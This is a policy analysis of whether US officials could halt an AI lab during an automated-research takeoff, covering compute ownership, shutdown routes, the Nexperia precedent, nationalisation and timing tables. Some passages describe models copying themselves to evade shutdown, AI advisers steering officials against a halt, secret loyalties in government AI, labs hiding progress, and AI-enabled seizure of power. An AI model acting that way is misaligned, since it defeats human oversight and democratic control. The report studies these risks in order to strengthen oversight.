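The largest AI data centres are too big to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), in November two sites could draw more power than San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average, and a third could draw about as much.

| Site | Owner | Users | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
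| Colossus 2 | SpaceX's AI division | Its owner, Cursor and Anthropic | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW |

The ranking is approximate, since another page from Epoch AI gives Colossus 2 a capacity of 1,246 megawatts. Ownership matters more than rank here, because Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work on other companies' machines, and officials could go to Amazon or Oracle without the lab's consent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are American companies with many other businesses, which few of them would risk to help a customer defy the government.

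This works less well against Google or Meta, because each owns both the lab and the machines. It may also become less effective against the other labs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want their own computing power, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026.

Officials could also cut off the electricity. A utility can disconnect a data centre quickly, and backup generators usually have enough fuel for only hours or days. But some sites have their own gas turbines, so officials would have to cut off the gas as well. The utility's meter would at least show whether a lab that claimed to have stopped was still running its chips.

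Pressure through banks or staff would work more slowly. If a bank froze a lab's accounts, the lab would miss its next payment for computing, but a cloud company would probably not cut off a large customer over one late bill. Employees could refuse to take part in something illegal, and many would, but as AI takes over the research, the lab can continue with fewer of them.

An incomplete halt might achieve little. If officials shut down nine-tenths of a lab's computing power, *AI 2027* estimates that its human researchers would slow by only 40%. A lab with automated research would also lose nine-tenths of its AI researchers, which would halve its pace in Davidson and Houlden's median case (10^−0.3 ≈ 0.5). If the two effects multiply, the lab keeps 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of its speed. If automation had already made its research eight times faster, it would still improve its software more than twice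 as fast as when people did the research. The true figure could be higher, because the two effects partly overlap, or lower, because a small cluster can't train the largest models.

Officials would therefore have to find nearly all the chips a lab could use, including any it rented in a hurry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted 13 large American sites with about 15% of all the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Epoch AI also found that frontier labs probably use less than half of the worldwide total, so other companies have plenty of hardware that could run a copied model. An order to the big cloud companies would block most of that use, at least inside the United States, but an order to the lab alone would not.

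If a cloud company runs the machines and cooperates, a shutdown should take hours. If the lab owns the building and refuses, officials would need to go to court and send people in, which might take a few days to two weeks. That range is a guess, because no AI lab has resisted such an order. Both estimates assume that the lab knows where its AI is running. If a model had copied itself onto other people's computers, the lab could obey the order completely and the model would still be running.

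### Fifty days at Nexperia

To control a company, a government needs people to follow its decisions while the company keeps operating. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government tried to control Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers.

On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He accused the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign company, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). American pressure also played a part. Associated Press (2025) reports that US officials had told the Dutch that Zhang should be replaced.

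The order let the ministry block or reverse decisions at Nexperia. The company could no longer move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions without approval (Saha, 2025, *Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia*). At the same time, the ministry had to organise the supervision itself. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* reports that a decree issued the same day named the supervisory authority, and that an official who screened foreign investments later joined its management.

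| Date | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 0 | The minister issues the order |
| 1 October | 1 | A Dutch court suspends Zhang |
| 4 October | 4 | China bans exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations |
| 12 October | 12 | The minister makes the order public |
| 26 October | 26 | Headquarters stops sending wafers to the Chinese plant |
| 19 November | 50 | The minister suspends the order |

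The court acted separately from the minister. Members of Nexperia's board had asked the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, which handles disputes inside companies, to investigate how Zhang ran the business. After a hearing on 6 October, the court kept him suspended, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of the company's shares in the hands of a trustee. Within about a week of the minister's order, Zhang had lost his job and Wingtech its power over the board.

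Neither the minister nor the court could do the same in China. Nexperia makes wafers, the discs that hold unfinished chips, in Europe, but it sent about 70% of its chips to a plant in Dongguan to be cut, packaged and tested. The export ban kept those chips in China. The Chinese managers then told their staff they didn't have to follow instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen. Headquarters responded by withholding wafers, which put pressure on the plant but also deprived Nexperia's customers of chips. Carmakers in several countries warned that they might have to stop production.

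The order never gave the Dutch control of the Dongguan plant. Exports began to resume in November because the American and Chinese presidents had reached a trade deal, and Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill. According to a correction to *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025), the suspension did not reinstate Zhang, whom the court had removed. Nexperia still had to tell the minister about certain transfers. The company said it could not restore its full supply chain without more cooperation from its Chinese units.

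The order was better at blocking actions than at compelling them. Officials in The Hague could veto a transfer if they heard about it, but to get chips packaged they needed the cooperation of managers and workers on the other side of the world, whose own government supported them.

An American lab with most of its computers in the United States would be easier to control than Nexperia. Its data centres abroad could give it similar protection if the host governments wanted to help, but few of them would confront Washington over one company. The greater difficulty might be a united leadership, because the Dutch had help from allies on Nexperia's board who wanted Zhang gone. If a lab's leaders were united, the many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who were worried about their companies' models in November 2026 might help the government instead.

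A veto is also less useful when the supervisors can't keep up. A ministry can review the sale of a factory in a week, but in the median takeoff a lab's software would nearly double in that time. Many of the decisions behind the improvement would also be too small or too technical for an official to recognise as important. Vetoes over a few large steps, such as starting a training run or copying a model to another country, would be easier to enforce.

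### Whether Washington could run a lab

The day after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the economist Tyler Cowen considered what the government could do next. His Marginal Revolution post *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* lists constraints on the government, including that it can't nationalise the AI companies "and then proceed to run them effectively".

Cowen gave no argument for that line, though his other constraints help to explain it. The government needs the companies to stay in business, to recruit foreign researchers and to keep ahead of China. He expected the government to add some safeguards and let the model return, and it did. He also expected it to repeat the dispute with later models, each time from a weaker position. Cowen isn't a neutral observer, since he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, as he discloses in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*. He also has a reason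 not to want the state to succeed. In March he had written in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) that the biggest risk was that the government with the most powerful AI would itself become the bad guy.

jhallard, a blogger who used to work on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that nobody has a reliable recipe for a leading model. Much of what a lab knows is in the heads of a few specialists. Many of them are already rich, and California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for enormous sums and still didn't catch up.

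He imagines the government forcing a lab to remove a model's objections to military work. The staff take twice as long as usual to deliver the new version because they have stopped working late and started writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior people leave within a month. Investors see that the state can requisition what they paid for, so the lab struggles to raise money and the government has to bail it out. Officials then ask for board seats, reports and security clearances, which slow the work further, and by the time they have full control, the best models are elsewhere.

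The story is invented, and each step could go differently. A government that paid well and left the research alone might lose few people, as the US government did with the physicists of the Manhattan Project. But even the Chinese government seems to take the risk of losing researchers seriously. The Cairo Review argues that China can compel its companies far more easily than the United States can, but prefers to steer them because a nationalised lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power.

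Others would accept the risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders think the companies have come to protect investors instead of the public. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they would let the government step in if the companies failed financially. That would at least avoid part of jhallard's spiral, since the investors would already have left.

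jhallard's own essay contains the best reply to Cowen. If a lab depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, they can ruin it by leaving. But if it depends on 15 executives who oversee automated research, the government can handle it much like a defence contractor, because it knows how to pressure and replace executives. He suggests the state might do best to wait until automation has removed the staff's leverage, though he concedes that the last 50 people might be impossible to replace.

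This reply becomes strongest at about the point where a takeoff starts, but the government would then depend on the AI. In jhallard's story, the model itself refuses some military requests because its training built in those refusals. An AI workforce trained to follow the lab's instructions might also refuse a new owner's instructions. Officials would need someone to retrain it, and the people best able to do that would be the few who had just lost control of the company.

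Seizing the assets for another lab wouldn't avoid this delay. By jhallard's estimate, another company with the right skills could use captured data centres within weeks, but redirected orders for new chips would take months or years. The company would then need to learn how the model works without the people who built it. A government that took over at the start of a four-month takeoff could easily spend most of that time restarting the research. This would stop the old lab from securing the outcome, but the state wouldn't have secured it either.

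### When the government needs the lab

A government that could stop a lab may decide not to because it relies on the lab's products. According to The Cairo Review, the National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Losing such a tool would harm an agency's work immediately, while the danger from the lab is still a forecast. Removal also takes time, and the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products was two months longer than the shortest takeoff considered here.

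An order could stop only the work on new models and let the military keep the ones it already uses. Generals would find that easier to accept, but they would know that a rival's newer models might soon outperform theirs, particularly in cyberwarfare, where being a few months behind may matter a lot.

Officials could also come to rely on a lab's model for advice. A minister's staff might use it to summarise intelligence, draft legal opinions and estimate how dangerous the lab's research is. A model trained to favour the lab's interests, or one with goals of its own, could make a halt seem unnecessary or illegal without telling an obvious lie. This is more speculative than military dependence, and a simple precaution is to ask a competitor's model the same question, as long as the two labs don't share an interest in the answer.

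Fear of a rival state is already affecting policy. Cowen counts the race with China among his constraints, and jhallard, who put the American lead at about seven months in early 2026, warns that every month of disruption at home shortens it by a month. By his figure, halting every American lab for three months would use up nearly half the lead. Halting one lab would reduce the lead much less, because in late 2026 another American company had a model about as good. The fear is therefore a much stronger reason against halting the whole industry than against halting any single company. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition, which would weaken the fear further if they are right.

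The Cairo Review argues the opposite, that dependence leads governments to tighten control. Once models are central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, the state will want guaranteed access and the power to overrule the company. The Review lists four things that could push Washington towards taking charge of a lab: military dependence, a model with a widely recognised dangerous ability, a major advance that officials learn about too late, and a Chinese breakthrough. All four could occur during a takeoff.

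The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic supports this view, since the Pentagon would hardly have threatened the company over a less useful product. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, says he has spent six months warning other technology executives that they will be nationalised. His warning is weaker evidence, because he was partly worried about public anger over layoffs.

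Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different orders. A government that depends on a lab has more reason to take control of it but less reason to shut it down. Losing control would end a lab's plan to secure the outcome itself, even if its computers kept running. However, the government would need time to take control through contracts, security clearances and on-site officials. It would have that time in a five-year takeoff, but in a four-month one it might have to choose between leaving the lab alone and switching off a model that its own agencies were using.

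## Putting the estimates together

If officials hear of a takeoff within a few weeks and are willing to halt the lab, they will usually act long before the lab can secure the outcome. The lab has its best chance if the government hears late, or hears in time and does nothing.

The lab finishes first if its takeoff (T) plus its conversion time (C) is shorter than the government's notice lag (N) plus its reaction time (R). Suppose for now that both totals are counted from the day AI takes over nearly all of the lab's research. The lab might face one of three kinds of government. A prepared and informed government understands the advance after six weeks, because the lab reports fully, and halts the lab a day later with an order it has already drafted. An informed but unprepared government understands just as soon, but needs three weeks to work out an order and two more to enforce it against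 a lab that resists. A government that learns of the advance only at release understands it after six months and then needs the same five weeks.

The one-day order applies only to the prepared government, because Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests that officials had the June 2026 directive ready before Fable 5 came out.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
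| Takeoff | 4, 18 or 60 months | Modelled, partly from guesses |
| Conversion time | 3, 18 or 60 months | Guessed |
| Gap between the starts of the two clocks | None | Assumed |
| Wait until officials hear | 2 weeks with full reports, 5 months at release | Guessed |
| Time to understand the advance | 1 month | Guessed |
| Prepared order | 1 day | Measured in June 2026, for products on sale |
| Unprepared order | 3 weeks | Guessed from the 2020 ventilator contract |
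| Enforcement against a lab that resists | 2 weeks | Guessed |

### The comparison in full

The last three columns show how many months before the lab finishes each government would halt it.

| Takeoff | Conversion | Lab finishes after | Prepared and informed | Informed, unprepared | Learns at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 7 months | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4 days too late |
| 4 months | 18 months | 22 months | 21 | 19 | 15 |
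| 4 months | 60 months | 64 months | 63 | 61 | 57 |
| 18 months | 3 months | 21 months | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months | 35 | 33 | 29 |
| 18 months | 60 months | 78 months | 77 | 75 | 71 |
| 60 months | 3 months | 63 months | 62 | 60 | 56 |
| 60 months | 18 months | 78 months | 77 | 75 | 71 |
| 60 months | 60 months | 120 months | 119 | 117 | 113 |

The lab wins one of the 27 comparisons. In that comparison, if AI takes over the research on 1 January, the takeoff ends on 1 May, the lab checks its AI until 1 July, and it completes its decisive intervention on 1 August. Officials get access to the model on 1 June, thirty days before release, and understand it by 1 July. They have an order by 22 July and finish enforcing it on 5 August, four days after the lab has secured the outcome.

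The inputs are too rough for a four-day difference to show who would finish first. If the government had prepared its order, it would have halted the lab on 2 July, a month before the lab could finish. The fast takeoff in this row isn't far-fetched, since Davidson and Houlden's simulations gave a 10% to 40% chance of six years of progress within four months. The three-month conversion is much more doubtful. In the rows with longer conversions, a lead of one to three months would run out well before the lab finished, so its rivals might stop it even if no government did.

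At the end of 2026 the United States looked unprepared. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* came out in September. A new federal task force has 120 days to make recommendations, reportedly including how Washington should respond to AI incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). The shortest takeoff would take the same amount of time.

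### How late a government can learn

The longest notice lag that still leaves a government enough time is the deadline minus its reaction time. If a four-month takeoff is followed by a three-month conversion, and the deadline is the day the lab finishes, a government that needs five weeks to act can take up to 25 weeks to understand what is happening.

But that deadline is an optimistic estimate of how long the government has. Once a lab controls AI far beyond human ability, it might be able to defeat an order by hiding copies of the model or disrupting the agencies sent to stop it. The government would then have to act before the end of the takeoff. The deadline could be even earlier. Forethought argues that people could gain and entrench control of a country or a company with AI of intermediate ability, since seizing power with AI's help is easier for people who already have some power.

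The next table shows the break-even notice lag for each deadline, with a reaction time of five weeks and a conversion of three months.

| Takeoff | Deadline when the lab finishes | Deadline when takeoff ends | Deadline halfway through takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25 weeks | 12 weeks | Under 4 weeks |
| 18 months | 20 months | 17 months | 8 months |
| 60 months | 62 months | 59 months | 29 months |

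Full reports give a notice lag of six weeks, which meets every deadline except the earliest one for a four-month takeoff. Quarterly summaries give a lag of about four months, which is too long if a lab can resist by the end of a four-month takeoff. A government that learns at release misses all three deadlines in the top row but none of the others. For an 18-month takeoff, even a year's delay is short enough unless the lab can resist halfway through.

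Governments have less time to act if nothing alarming is visible on the first day of the takeoff. If the first warning comes a month in, every figure in the table falls by a month, and the government facing the earliest deadline has no time left.

### When procedure matters more than notice

An informed executive can issue an order in days or weeks, which is less time than takeoff lasts in most estimates. This suggests that notice and willingness matter more than the speed of procedure, and the inputs mostly support this. Preparing the order in advance saves 34 days, while moving from notice at release to full reports saves four and a half months. If officials are unwilling to act, the reaction time has no limit and the lab wins in every row of the comparison, unless a rival stops it.

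The conclusion doesn't hold when the deadline is very early. If a lab could resist two months into a four-month takeoff, an informed government with an order ready would halt it with more than two weeks to spare. Without an order ready, the same government would be more than two weeks late, even though it learned of the danger on the same day.

It also fails if the executive can't act alone. An unprepared legislature takes one to three years to pass a new law. Even if officials understood the danger after six weeks, a law that took one year would come too late for a lab that needed seven months, and one that took three years would come too late in four of the nine rows. A court injunction that protected the lab for seven months would also let it finish first in the seven-month row.

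A takeoff lasting days or weeks would leave almost no time for any procedure. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 premise that self-improving AI reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less". A one-day order would be quick enough for a three-week takeoff only if officials understood what was happening within 20 days. The paper objects to scenarios in which such a fast takeoff requires inventions and experiments in the physical world, because those take time. That objection supports a long conversion better than a long takeoff, since a lab may be able to improve software without building anything. But a long conversion also helps the government. If a lab still needed three months after a three-week takeoff and couldn't resist in the meantime, even the unprepared government would halt it five weeks before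 it finished.

Very fast takeoffs may deserve more weight than they get in the simulations. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a co-author accepted that the range for the distance to the limits of software should be much wider. A wider range would make dramatic explosions more likely.

Even a one-day response is too slow for some incidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that people could lose control of AI faster than they can make decisions. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. These could cut the reaction time almost to zero. For an AI that deliberately works to undermine human control, he recommends escalating measures that somebody has to authorise, which would bring back the delay. The circuit breakers might not trip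 at all if a lab's AI were obeying the lab.

### What each side expects of the other

So far this report has treated the lab's speed and the government's speed as independent, but each side can change its behaviour based on what it expects the other to do.

A government that expects a takeoff may act before it begins. After the June order, the Trump administration didn't wait for another jailbreak before intervening again. By July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Suppose an alarming event prompts the government to start responding three months before the takeoff. Instead of acting on 5 August, it would act on 5 May. That is almost three months before the lab finishes but four days after the takeoff ends, so it could still be too late if the lab can resist by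 then.

Officials don't always respond to warnings in this way. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, sees a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Yet government and industry may each expect the other to deal with the danger. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* describes policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AIs under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will solve the problem. If both wait, neither begins to respond when a warning comes.

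Labs may hide their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that hidden progress can also make labs less willing to slow down. In its model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is high, the leader pauses to let safety catch up. When it is low, both companies race, and in between either outcome is possible.

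Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each company's progress stays hidden until it deploys its AI. A company that breaks the mutual restraint can now build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Their model has no government in it, but it suggests that a long notice lag could both delay officials and shorten T. More openness would give the government earlier notice and make the labs more willing to pause.

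The table below gives the chance that a lab concealing its progress finishes before the government halts it, assuming officials need two months to investigate after a disclosure and five weeks to act.

| Lab finishes after | 10% chance of exposure each month | 1% chance of exposure each month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 67% | 96% |
| 21 months | 15% | 84% |
| 36 months | 3% | 72% |
| 63 months | Under 1% | 55% |

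The 10% column assumes that about 1,000 employees know of the advance, and the 1% column assumes about 100. Concealment therefore changes the comparison more than any plausible delay in issuing an order. If very few people know, even a middle takeoff usually favours the lab. But a company would struggle to keep the chance at 1% for five years, because staff leave and the AI's effects become harder to hide.

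A lab that expected a halt might also hurry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They were competing with another player, not a regulator, so this is only indirect evidence about labs that fear intervention.

If a concealing lab skipped its two months of safety checks, it would finish in five months instead of seven, and its chance of finishing first would rise from 67% to 82%. But careless work causes incidents that attract attention. If hurrying tripled the monthly chance of exposure to 30%, the lab's chance of finishing first would fall to 52%, below the 67% it would have had with the checks. The lab would also be relying on an AI that it had not checked for safety.

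### AI that works for the government

Officials could use AI to read a lab's reports, test its claims and draft an order. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to bring AI into policymaking so that institutions can respond faster. If AI let officials understand an advance in one week instead of a month, and write an order in one week instead of three, enforcement would still take two weeks, because people have to go to buildings and shut down machines.

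The informed but unprepared government would then halt the lab after six weeks instead of eleven, which is soon enough even if the lab could resist two months into a four-month takeoff. The government that learns at release would act on 29 June, a month before the lab finished, instead of 5 August. It would still be two months late if the lab could resist once takeoff ended, because the government's AI would have nothing to analyze for the first five months. Faster analysis is therefore most useful to a government that already gets information from the lab.

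Forethought doubts that AI advisers can speed up decisions as much as AI speeds up research. Good decisions still depend on how fast people think and on institutional schedules. If technology advanced ten times as fast but people thought no faster, it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. An official could remove that limit by letting the AI decide as well as advise, but then the order would no longer reflect the official's judgement, as it was supposed to.

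### Acting quickly and acting well

Every halt counts as a success in these calculations, even if the government stops the wrong lab or stops one for a bad reason. Forethought recounts that Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks". At ten times the speed, the 13-day crisis would have lasted 31 hours, somewhat longer than the day or so officials took in June 2026 to get from Amazon's warning to an order.

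Their response that June was quick, but it isn't clear that it was right. According to the administration's account in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. But a source close to Anthropic, cited by Axios, said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and officials had not objected. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, yet the order applied only to Anthropic's.

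Ordering only one lab to stop can make matters worse. Suppose a careful lab starts a four-month takeoff, and a careless rival starts its own a month later and plans to skip the safety checks. An informed but unprepared government halts only the careful lab, after eleven weeks. The rival then finishes at six months with an untested AI. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse a badly designed power by slowing every company except one it favours.

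The quality of the decision also depends on who advises the president. The government's AI testing centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about their independence. Reporting directly to the White House could help the government react faster, but it could also make it harder for testers to tell the president that a favoured lab is dangerous or that an unpopular one is safe.

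A government may also understand the danger and decide not to act. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Trump indefinitely postponed signing an executive order on AI testing, after lobbying by Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Twelve days later he signed the order that made early testing voluntary, and ten days after that his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. By November, according to Kornbluh, he was saying that the United States opposed "anything to control" the technology. A president who takes a day to halt a lab in one month could therefore refuse to do so in another.

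Fear of a rival country makes refusal more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. They could decide this quickly, with full information and an order ready to sign, and the lab would then have as long as it needed.

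## What follows from each answer

If a lab secured the outcome, nobody could overrule it, including voters, judges, legislators and the president. This would be true whether officials found out too late or a president chose not to act.

### If the lab is faster

Chan and colleagues argue that the checks within and between companies, states and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A lab might escape these checks without force. A group with secret access to the best model could use it to work out how to persuade the few officials whose decisions matter most.

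An older check is that whoever seizes a country needs soldiers to obey and civil servants to keep working. On this point the paper cites Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. The check weakens as a state automates its main functions, because fewer people are in a position to refuse.

A lab could also prepare its advantage long before using it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR employee, warns that a company could build secret loyalties into the AI systems that governments and armies depend on. Such a system would behave normally until the people it was secretly loyal to needed it. Officials might believe they had the lab under control without knowing that it controlled the AI systems they relied on.

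If a lab could secure the outcome before government could act, only its own choices would limit what it did next. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a fast intelligence explosion, the world's course could depend for a time on whoever built AGI first. It would be up to that group whether to publish its model or hand the weights to elected leaders.

A lab might choose well, but the objection from legitimacy is that it has no right to choose, because the people who would live with the result did not appoint it and could not dismiss it. Aschenbrenner gives a practical version in *IV. The Project*. He argues that the American military could already seize power, but centuries-old laws, courts and habits, such as generals refusing illegal orders, prevent it. Nobody tries to balance the army by giving companies their own nuclear weapons. He adds that the special governance structures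 of AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested.

Defenders of a private lab can reply that a careful lab may still decide better than a rushed government. Its staff would have studied the model for months, while officials might have a day, as they did in June 2026. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a public project but lists bureaucracy, worse decisions and concentrated power among its drawbacks compared with well-regulated private development.

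That comparison supports the case for a faster lab less than it seems to. A lab that can finish before the government acts is no longer well regulated. It may not be careful either, since skipping two months of safety checks is one of the easiest ways to finish first. The reply is strongest for a narrow emergency act, such as stopping a rival's runaway AI and then handing control back. Knowing more about a model than officials do doesn't qualify its makers to decide how people should be governed afterwards.

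### Why the rules have to come first

Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. The earlier estimates support this, because in the shortest case a lab finishes in seven months, while an unprepared legislature needs at least a year to pass a law.

Bargaining power is another reason to agree on limits early. A lab that already has overwhelming power gains nothing by accepting limits on that power. Anthropic and OpenAI were about even in late 2026, so each had a reason to want limits on the winner in case the other one won. That reason disappears once one of them takes a clear lead. Republicans and Democrats are in a similar position, because neither party knows who will be president in 2029 and hold whatever powers Congress grants now.

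Rules made in advance also need a trigger that people can recognise under pressure. For example, a law might require a lab to pause and admit assessors once AI completed half of its research with only high-level supervision. Half is arbitrary, and a company could dispute what counts as supervision. But a crude threshold that takes effect in a week may be more useful than a precise one that takes eleven weeks to assess, which is how long METR's study of Anthropic took.

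### How much time the proposals would save

Chan and colleagues don't say how many weeks their proposals would gain. The figures below come from applying the earlier estimates, assuming that each measure is already in force when the takeoff starts.

| Measure | Effect | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports instead of notice at release | Notice lag falls from 6 months to 6 weeks | 4.5 months |
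| Full reports instead of quarterly summaries | Notice lag falls from 4 months to 6 weeks | 2.5 months |
| A month's outside check before each new model does research | Six generations each wait a month | 6 months |
| A cap of one year's worth of progress every six months | A 4-month takeoff lasts 36 months | 32 months |
| An emergency plan with the order already drafted | Issuing the order takes 1 day instead of 3 weeks | 20 days |
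| Shutdown procedures agreed with data centres | Enforcement takes hours instead of 2 weeks | Nearly 2 weeks |

The savings overlap, so it would be wrong to add them all up. Most also require a law or a willing company.

Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't cover internal research or don't specify what to measure. They want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI systems that do research. Analysts need those figures to estimate r. Knowing r wouldn't help the government issue an order sooner, but it would give officials a better idea of how long they have to act. If r is 1.9, the takeoff might last four months. If it is 0.8, they probably have about five years, which is long enough to pass ordinary legislation.

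They also suggest having auditors or a government body either test a model before the lab uses it internally or work inside the company. One of their examples is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants. The six-month delay in the table applies if a lab can't use a new model for research until the check is over. That would stretch a four-month takeoff to ten months, and officials would hear about each model before the lab used it.

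A cap on progress would gain far more time than any other measure. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because someone would have to measure a year's worth of progress inside a company that wants to go faster. If only American labs had to obey it, Chinese labs would catch up. Chan and colleagues therefore pair such limits with tools for verifying international agreements.

The agreements with data centres could include ways to pause particular research workloads. Officials could then stop a lab's automated research without cutting off its customers, which would make an order easier to sign. Testing dangerous models on computers with no outside connection would make it more likely that switching off the lab's machines also switched off its AI, though it wouldn't save time.

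Their emergency plans, like the kill-switch bills in Congress, don't cover a lab whose AI does exactly what the lab wants. The examples they give are mass unemployment, conflict between states and a loss of control over AI. War games, which they also recommend, would be a cheap way to expose this gap.

### If the government is faster

A government that could halt a lab but doesn't is in effect permitting it to continue. The government can withdraw that permission at any time, and the lab needs it until the outcome is secure. In the middle case that takes three years, so a takeoff that began in January 2027 would end under a different president from the one who first allowed it. The lab would then need the consent of two administrations, possibly from opposing parties.

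A lab in this position should plan less for acting alone and more for the terms on which the state gets involved. Anthropic negotiated late in its dispute with the Pentagon, and the Pentagon gave it three days to give in. A government can pressure one company because it can buy from another, so terms that all the leading labs adopted in advance would be harder to break.

The terms should settle who may give the lab orders, what a halt covers, which safety and security work continues during a halt, and when each order expires unless officials renew it. Without such terms, a government could impose its own. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept defence contracts and to reserve so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. Shareholders would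 still own the labs, but the labs could do little without the state.

The lab also needs evidence that officials can use. If the company's own staff write a summary, officials have to take it on trust when they have most reason not to. The lab could instead keep a classified file of the results it redacts from public reports, with enough detail for a government tester to repeat the main experiments. Updating the file every month would let officials follow a trend. The file would also help a careful lab argue that an order should cover its careless rival.

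Finally, the lab has to consider that the government itself might misuse the AI. Chan and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- a requirement that AI systems used by the state follow the law
- publication of the main instructions that govern those systems
- AI tools that help one branch of government check another
- access to capable AI for citizens and civil society groups, so that they can detect and contest unlawful uses

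A lab could support the first two by training the models it builds for government to refuse illegal orders and by letting outsiders test whether they do. But the lab shouldn't be the only one able to change those refusals. A general would reasonably object to a weapon that a company could switch off, and a citizen might object to a company deciding which orders were legal. An independent auditor or a court would protect the refusals better than either the lab or the ministry that uses the model.

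### How much control the state should take

Events in 2026 most resemble soft nationalization. Within a few months the US government ordered two models offline, gained early access to others and began to influence who could use them, all without buying a company. Officials who want to keep AI from foreign rivals, or secure it for the military, need control over particular uses. Contracts and licences can give them that control with far less expense and legal trouble than ownership.

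History offers some support for this forecast. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private firms developed and spread it, and the state remained a customer. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing. But no electricity company was a few months away from being able to defy its government. If officials believed an AI lab was that close, they would probably find the money and the legal argument to take it over. Gradual control would also come too late for the shortest takeoff if the pressure builds over two to five years.

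Aschenbrenner expects a more centralised government project, which would also enforce a ban on dangerous projects elsewhere. He doesn't want the state to keep the technology for itself. He expects AI companies to return to civilian products once the immediate danger has passed, much as Boeing built bombers with the military and then used what it had learned to make the 707 airliner.

His plan depends on the state giving power back, just as a private exit depends on the lab doing so. He would answer that a democracy has courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders. But AI weakens some of those checks. If it does the work of officers and officials, far fewer people could refuse. A government project would therefore need new safeguards from the start.

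Some people want public ownership for reasons unrelated to takeoff. Schneier and Sanders would let the United States take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandoned them, and split each company in two. The research would go to national laboratories supervised by Congress. Researchers would earn civil service pay, and those who objected could leave. The data centres would be run like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

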